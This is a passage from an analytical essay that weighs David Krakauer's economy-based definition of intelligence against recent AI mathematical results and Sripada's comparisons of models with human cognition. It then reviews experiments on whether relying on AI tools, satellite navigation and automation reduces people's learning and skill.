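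Krakauer's other evidence in 2023 was that GPT-4, despite its vast number of parameters, struggled to add longer numbers, while a 1970s Hewlett-Packard calculator computed logarithms with one kilobyte of stored program. He added that a model which passes its sums to a calculator is still unlike a person, who can learn to calculate with an imagined abacus. The arithmetic example shows that GPT-4 used its resources inefficiently, but it is a poor guide to what else a system can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that failure at an obvious task doesn't rule out outstanding general intelligence, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't establish it.

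### The mathematical results of 2026

By 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, said on the podcast Mindscape that it had just solved three Erdős problems in two weeks. Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. On 30 November, Ball (2026) asked in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* what role remained for people in science, and complained that so little wisdom guides the development of AI.

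These results refute the library claim, since no library contains a proof that nobody has written. Most mathematicians only recombine known techniques, so saying the same of the machines doesn't rescue the claim. Krakauer's other 2023 remark, that a trained network is a theory, has held up much better.

His definition of intelligence is harder to refute because it concerns economy, and a proof doesn't show how economically anyone found it. But the results are awkward for the 2025 paper, which uses the mathematician as its model of intelligence. Either research problems can be solved without a mathematician's analogies, which makes the example less convincing, or the machines are making analogies of some kind. We can't tell which from the proofs alone, just as we can't tell how a network adds from a score of 80%.

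Krakauer would also have to say whether only the solution must be simple or the search for it must be efficient too. A machine might use an enormous amount of computation to produce a half-page result that mathematicians use for decades. That would be intelligent by his 2015 wording, a very simple solution to a complex problem, but it may not be by the 2025 wording, which also counts energy and speed. Human mathematics can also take a lot of time and energy, if we include everyone who worked on a problem and failed.

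Researchers could test for economy directly by checking whether a system reuses a few ideas across many proofs, and whether learning one idea makes later problems easier to solve. Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and that AI is an "alien intelligence". Without such methods, ruling out intelligence in a model is as hard as establishing it.

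In the meantime, the definition is little help in predicting what machines will be able to do, though it may help predict their costs and their trouble with problems where data are scarce. But in 2023 Krakauer doubted that more data and computing power would bring true scientific revolutions rather than better predictions. A proof is not a prediction in his sense. He could still answer that Erdős posed the questions, and that a revolution changes which questions people ask. The distinction is fair, but it concedes to machines a large part of what working mathematicians do.

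### Sripada's "cognitive cousins"

Sripada disputes the idea that models are alien. On Mindscape he called them our cognitive cousins, drawing on work with the psychologist and linguist Rick Lewis. Models have trouble with the same awkward sentences as people do, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Given a list of words, they also give more weight to the first and last than to those in the middle.

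His best evidence concerns two kinds of thinking. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic responses from slow reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Sripada compares the first to a model's use of facts stored in its weights, and the second to in-context learning, in which the model picks up a new task from its prompt while the weights stay fixed. If the prompt says that Einstein is German and Gandhi is Indian, the model will continue "Marie Curie is" with a nationality, although it has many other facts about her.

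Sripada's laboratory set habit against rule in a small model that had learned only to predict text. The prompt states that a crayon is red and asks for its colour, but a rule requires the model to swap red and blue, so the habitual answer competes with the rule. Making the rule very long worsened the model's performance when habit and rule conflicted but not when they agreed, as it would in people. Sripada also compares the model's architecture to production systems, an older theory of mind in which many if-then rules update a shared memory. He concedes that engineers built this feature in and that the model didn't learn it.

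He explains the similarities by saying that prediction is a very powerful training signal, and that hard problems have few good solutions. Systems that start out differently should therefore converge as their tasks get harder.

Krakauer can reply that much of this is irrelevant. He wants a definition of intelligence that covers octopuses, so resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient, and having trouble with the same sentences as people doesn't show economy. In-context learning challenges his view more seriously, because a model that learns a task from two examples is doing a lot with a little. It also looks rather like the learning from instruction that the 2025 paper said nobody had demonstrated in a language model.

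Krakauer's best reply is about data, and Sripada raises it himself. A child may need about 100 million words to become fluent, and a model 100 to 300 billion, which is one to three thousand times as many. Sripada calls this an embarrassment for his own position. Krakauer claimed a much larger gap in 2023, when he compared 1.5 megabytes for a human with hundreds of gigabytes for a model. But the human figure appears to estimate what people store when they learn a language, not what they hear, so Sripada's comparison is fairer. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) identifies a related difference, which is that models remember far more text than any reader could, and this makes them worse at imitating how people anticipate words.

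Sripada answers that a wasteful learner can end up with the same thing as an efficient one, just as two houses can have the same furniture even if one owner wasted a fortune on delivery. He adds that a small change in design might remove much of the waste, as earlier changes made very deep networks trainable. Krakauer can accept this and still count wasteful training against a model, since to him intelligence means economy. But then he needs to say when to start counting. A baby begins with a brain that evolution took billions of years to produce, and Krakauer describes organisms as records of their evolutionary history. If that history counts as training, people look far less economical. If it doesn't, one could argue that a model's training shouldn't count either, and that only its work on the current problem should.

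### Superintelligence and danger

Krakauer's attitude to superintelligence has changed less than the technology has. When Nautilus asked him in 2015 whether machines would come to dominate people, he joked that they might turn us into batteries and spend eternity meditating, and said the prospect was too far away to be very interesting. Later in the interview, he raised the more serious possibility that culture could become too complicated for human brains. He wondered whether it would then stop developing or become independent of us.

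In 2023 he asked Rutt whether talk of existential risk was neurotic or a form of marketing. He wanted regulators to look at precedents. Biologists had agreed to a moratorium on some genetic engineering soon after inventing it, and governments had signed treaties on nuclear weapons. Traffic lights, seat belts and similar measures had helped cut car deaths per mile by 95% in about a century. He thought modest rules of this kind would do more good than the drastic proposals being made at the time. Rutt replied that AI was moving much faster, and that anyone could adapt a small model for about $1,000, whereas the first atomic bomb had cost the equivalent of hundreds of billions.

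The example of cars works well for ordinary harms. People improved the rules by learning from many fatal accidents, each of which left almost everyone alive. The example offers little help with existential risk, which means an accident that nobody survives. According to the show notes of The Generalist, Krakauer still ranked the erosion of people's abilities as the more immediate threat in 2025. He may be right about the timing, but that doesn't show how large the later risk is.

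Language models could still be dangerous even if he is right that they lack intelligence. He told Middlebrooks that a virus can be less intelligent than a human and more adaptable, and that we had learned this a few years earlier. A virus kills without having any elegant ideas, and the danger from a machine likewise depends on what it can do, what it tends to do and who controls it. The 2025 paper already predicts that machines will surpass people at many tasks.

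Krakauer and Kempes discussed superintelligence only as a supposition in their Nautilus essay of November 2026, asking what would be left for scientists if machines soon solved every useful problem. They imagined aliens landing with all the answers. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and might spend generations working out what they know. Kempes and Krakauer think science seeks understanding as well as useful results, so the aliens would not remove the need for scientists. The essay describes the supposed machine as alien partly because its solutions are incomprehensible, which by Krakauer's own definition would be a reason not to call it intelligent.

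Besides chess, they offer two comparisons. A fast car could cover the marathon distance in about 12 minutes, but nobody thinks this makes the runners pointless. Quartz watches keep better time than mechanical ones, yet watchmakers still build intricate mechanisms to show their skill. Both examples show that an activity can keep its meaning after a machine outdoes it, but not that anyone will pay for it on the same scale. Krakauer had asked in 2023 whether society would tolerate a science that offered understanding without usefulness. The history of Swiss watchmaking suggests reason for concern, since the industry recovered only after quartz had devastated it, and did so by selling luxuries.

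## Experiments and field studies on dependence on machines

Krakauer has warned about dependence on machines for more than a decade, but he has not always meant the same thing by it. In the 2015 Nautilus interview he criticized "app intelligence", his name for software that recommends books, films and restaurants. He said that people who follow such recommendations no longer make reasoned decisions from their own experience, and that "the lake of free will has become a pond". He imagined a Voter App that would take a person's income, town and ideals and name a candidate, and an Eater App that would choose dinner from the phone's record of its owner's steps, tastes and illnesses. He objected to relying on such apps even though he thought the Voter App would clearly do better than most voters, who in his view go by a candidate's hair or manner of speaking.

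A year later, in his Nautilus essay, he wrote that he did not fear HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy". His examples were a navigation app that replaces the sense of direction and a health tracker that chooses from the menu. He compared people who rely on recommender systems to the lotus eaters in the *Odyssey*, sailors who tasted a delicious plant and stopped wanting to go home. By 2025 he was mainly worried about language models. In its show notes, The Generalist attributes cognitive atrophy partly to addictive, low-quality information, though this is the programme's wording and not his. This differs from dependence on a tool, since poor reading matter could harm someone who does all their own thinking.

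The 2015 warning is about who makes decisions, while the 2025 warning is about whether people can still think well. The two are separate because someone who lets an app choose every film may still be able to choose one. Nearly all the research concerns ability, which is the subject of the 2025 warning.

### Learning less and getting worse

To tell whether a competitive tool has left people "no better" or "worse", in Krakauer's words, researchers need to test them before they start using it. Comparing users with a group that practised without the tool shows instead whether the users learned less than they otherwise would have.

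Reports that AI harms learning can easily be mistaken for evidence that pupils got worse. Most experiments on AI compare final scores, so researchers usually mean that pupils who used it learned less than those who didn't. For example, a pupil who practises with a chatbot might improve from 40 to 50 on tests taken without it, while classmates who practise alone improve from 40 to 60.

### The abacus, the calculator and satellite navigation

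*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), by David Barner and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of training with the abacus, Krakauer's favourite complementary tool. The researchers followed 204 children in India for three years, starting when they were between five and seven. Some learned to calculate with an imagined abacus, and the others received extra lessons in conventional mathematics. The abacus pupils ended up better at arithmetic. This is good evidence that ordinary children in ordinary classrooms can internalize a physical tool, as Krakauer says.

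The trial offers much less support for his claim that skill with the abacus spreads to language and geometry. Barner and colleagues found no change in basic abilities such as working memory, but children who already had good spatial working memory gained more from the abacus lessons. The trial did not cover language, so it does not refute him, but it removes one of the more plausible ways the skill might spread. It also suggests that the abacus can be more complementary for some children than for others.

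Barner's comparison group did not use calculators, so the trial cannot show that calculators are any worse. Older research on that question fits poorly with Krakauer's view. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold pupils back. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found mixed results when pupils were tested without calculators, but no case in which calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills.

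The calculator, Krakauer's model example of a competitive tool, therefore does not reliably act as one in the classroom, probably because teachers kept teaching written arithmetic and made pupils practise it. Those studies provide little evidence about an adult who has not divided by hand for twenty years.

The evidence on navigation is weaker but more favourable to Krakauer. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes with a satellite navigation device, with a paper map, or after a researcher had shown them the way. The device users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also judged directions less accurately and drew poorer sketch maps than the people who had been shown the way. So they had learned less about the routes, but these results don't show whether using a device weakens a person's sense of direction.

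Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) came closer to testing for loss. They gave 50 regular drivers a set of virtual navigation tasks, and those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and the heavier users had declined more steeply. Retesting the same people is the right approach, but 13 is a very small sample, and the drivers chose for themselves how much to use satellite navigation. People whose spatial memory is already fading have a good reason to use it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because heavy users did not think they had a poor sense of direction, but that argument holds only if people judge their own sense of direction accurately.

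### Studying with AI and taking the test without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on AI and learning, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each one a teacher reviewed the material, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

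- with textbooks and notes only
- with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4
- with a tutor version of the same model, which had the solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and had instructions to give hints and not answers

Students who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students with books and notes, and those who used the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with books and notes, and the tutor group scored about the same.

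In Krakauer's terms, the plain chatbot was competitive. The tutor was hardly complementary either, because students who improved enormously while practicing with it had no visible advantage once it was taken away. Students who used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done.

The result is hard to apply to current models because the plain chatbot gave a correct answer only about half the time. A more accurate model would mislead fewer students, but it would also make copying its answers safer, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

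Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), found a similar pattern among adults. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance, so they appear to have learned much less while saving little time. Anthropic, which published the study, sells AI programming tools and so had a commercial interest in a more favorable result.

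Both experiments tested people within minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about lasting effects. Pia Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) tested 405 pupils, aged 14 and 15, three days after they had studied passages of text using a language model, taking notes, or doing both. Taking notes, with or without the model, led to better comprehension and memory than using the model alone. Most pupils nevertheless preferred the model and thought it more helpful.

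In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues measured effort as well as accuracy in trials with a total of 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After roughly ten minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse without it than people who had never had it, and were more likely to give up. The participants had probably got used to quick answers and found the next problem tedious, since ten minutes of help seems unlikely to weaken anyone's ability to reason. This effect may pass quickly, or it may become a habit with daily use.

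The study that attracted the most attention offers some of the weakest evidence that dependence on machines erodes skill. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither, and found the weakest connectivity among those using the model. Only 18 returned for the session in which the groups swapped. Sarkar (2025) urges care with the study in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*. Less brain activity is to be expected during an easier task, and it does not measure lost skill.

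### Contrary results

Other experiments found no harm, or found benefits. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2025), Matthias Lehmann, Philipp Cornelius and Fabian Sting ran two laboratory experiments with students learning to program and found that language models had no overall effect on learning. Two opposite effects seem to have offset each other. Students who had the model produce solutions covered more topics but understood each less well, while students who asked it for explanations understood more.

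Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. Half the students had the AI tutor for the first lesson and half for the second. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and the lesson took less time. In British secondary schools, Google and the education company Eedi tested the tutoring model LearnLM on 165 pupils, with human tutors checking every message before it was sent. Pupils who had its help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. Google built the model and helped run the trial, and a difference of 5.5 percentage points is small for a sample of that size.

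These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared AI with different things. Bastani and colleagues compared a chatbot with students practising on their own. Kestin and colleagues compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a class, and Google and Eedi compared supervised AI with human tutoring. An AI tutor might easily be better than a lesson but no better than an hour spent working through problems alone. But students tended to learn less when they had an assistant that would simply do the work and many of them let it.

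### Doctors and pilots

Studies of students learning something new cannot show whether experts lose what they already know. The best-known evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 procedures. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

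Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, about 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

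The study includes a measurement from before the doctors used AI, which most research lacks. But it has no comparison group of similar hospitals that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed in that time could explain the result. The centres' workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and doctors miss more when they are hurried.

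In the later examinations that did use AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, which is still below their rate without AI a few months before. The date of the appointment decided who got AI, so the patients in the two later groups should have been much alike. If the only change had been that the doctors now relied on AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they used to do without it. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were working under worse conditions, or their skill had fallen so far that AI could not make up for it. After only three months, the first two explanations seem at least as likely as the third.

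Even a real drop may be a temporary lapse rather than atrophy. A doctor who is used to AI drawing a box around each growth may search less carefully on a day without it, but be back to normal after a week. Researchers could check by testing doctors again after a month without AI. A better study would also introduce AI only at some centres, chosen at random.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments mostly well, even though they rarely practised either. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This pattern is relevant to Krakauer's concerns about dependence on machines, since he worries most about judgment. But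 without measurements from before these pilots flew automated aircraft, the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

### Does the harm come from the tool or from its use?

The Turkish experiment gives the clearest evidence that the harm depends on a chatbot's design. Both chatbots ran on the same model, and a different set of instructions was enough to remove the harm, so the technology itself cannot be the cause. The users' character alone does not explain it either, because the researchers assigned the versions. The design affected what students learned by changing what they could easily do.

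How people use a given design also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who handed the work over to the assistant typically scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain its code, scored 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and telling everyone else to imitate them might achieve little.

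*Lesser Apes*, an essay in The Generalist, argues that consumer chatbots tend to think for their users rather than with them, and recalls a question from the computer scientist Alan Kay: "How much help is too much help?" The essay also lists recent declines in reading and mathematics, but acknowledges that much of the data ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Something else must have caused those declines, so further poor results would not by themselves prove that chatbots were responsible.

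Some companies say they are changing how their chatbots work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) that its chatbot Claude now asks people to clarify their requests, and that this makes them "engage their brain more". That description is rather generous, because someone who specifies an essay more precisely has still not written it. Clark also suggested that later chatbots might withhold an answer until the user offers an idea of their own, which would be much closer to the tutor in the Turkish experiment. But people like getting answers. Kreijkes's pupils preferred the method that taught them less, and a student who finds the tutor annoying can switch to another chatbot.

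### When the tool is always at hand

Krakauer told Harris that people nearly always respond to his worry by saying that the tools are not going away, an answer he called "totally reasonable". It is sufficient for some skills, since few people suffer from being unable to do long division.

Even when a tool is available, people need to be able to tell when it is wrong. The National Education Policy Center retells a single anecdote from the Canadian Arctic, in which a search party in a blizzard was following a satellite navigation device towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice. An Inuit elder realised this and used the wind and snowdrifts to guide the party instead.

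Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and a professional working alone is right 80% of the time. If the professional uses the assistant, catches half of its errors and never wrongly overrules it, they will be right 97.5% of the time. If the professional loses all skill and accepts every answer, accuracy falls to 95%, which is still far better than 80%. So when the tool is very good and always available, losing the skill lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but this doubles the number of errors. That may be acceptable for choosing restaurants, but it is terrible in surgery. Shen and Tamkin found that debugging suffered most, which suggests that checking may be among the first skills that novices fail to acquire.

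The example assumes that the professional already has the skill. A senior programmer who hands over routine work learned to judge code by writing it for years, and it is unclear how a junior who never writes it will learn. Krakauer's argument is strongest for beginners, although his examples mostly concern adults who forget skills they once had.

### Judgment and autonomy

The evidence above has little bearing on the shrinking pond of free will. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School come closer with their work on what they call cognitive surrender, which they discussed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). In three experiments with 1,372 people, they set puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and offered an AI assistant that they had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the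 first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

This deference does look like the loss of judgment that Krakauer describes. But the puzzles have correct answers, and it can be sensible to follow a source that is usually right. Unlike the puzzles, his example of choosing dinner has no correct answer, and a voter who took the app's advice might choose the same candidate they would have picked after a month of study.

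Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards, though it presumably did not reduce their skill in writing or arguing.

To test the 2015 warning directly, researchers could give some people a recommender system for several months, take it away, and then record how many options they considered before choosing and whether they stood by their choices after seeing the alternatives. The researchers would still have to decide which wishes to count as a person's own. Krakauer's own example raises the same problem. He advises us to heed the "wise counsel of Odysseus", who dragged his weeping men back to the ships even though, having eaten the lotus, they wanted to stay.
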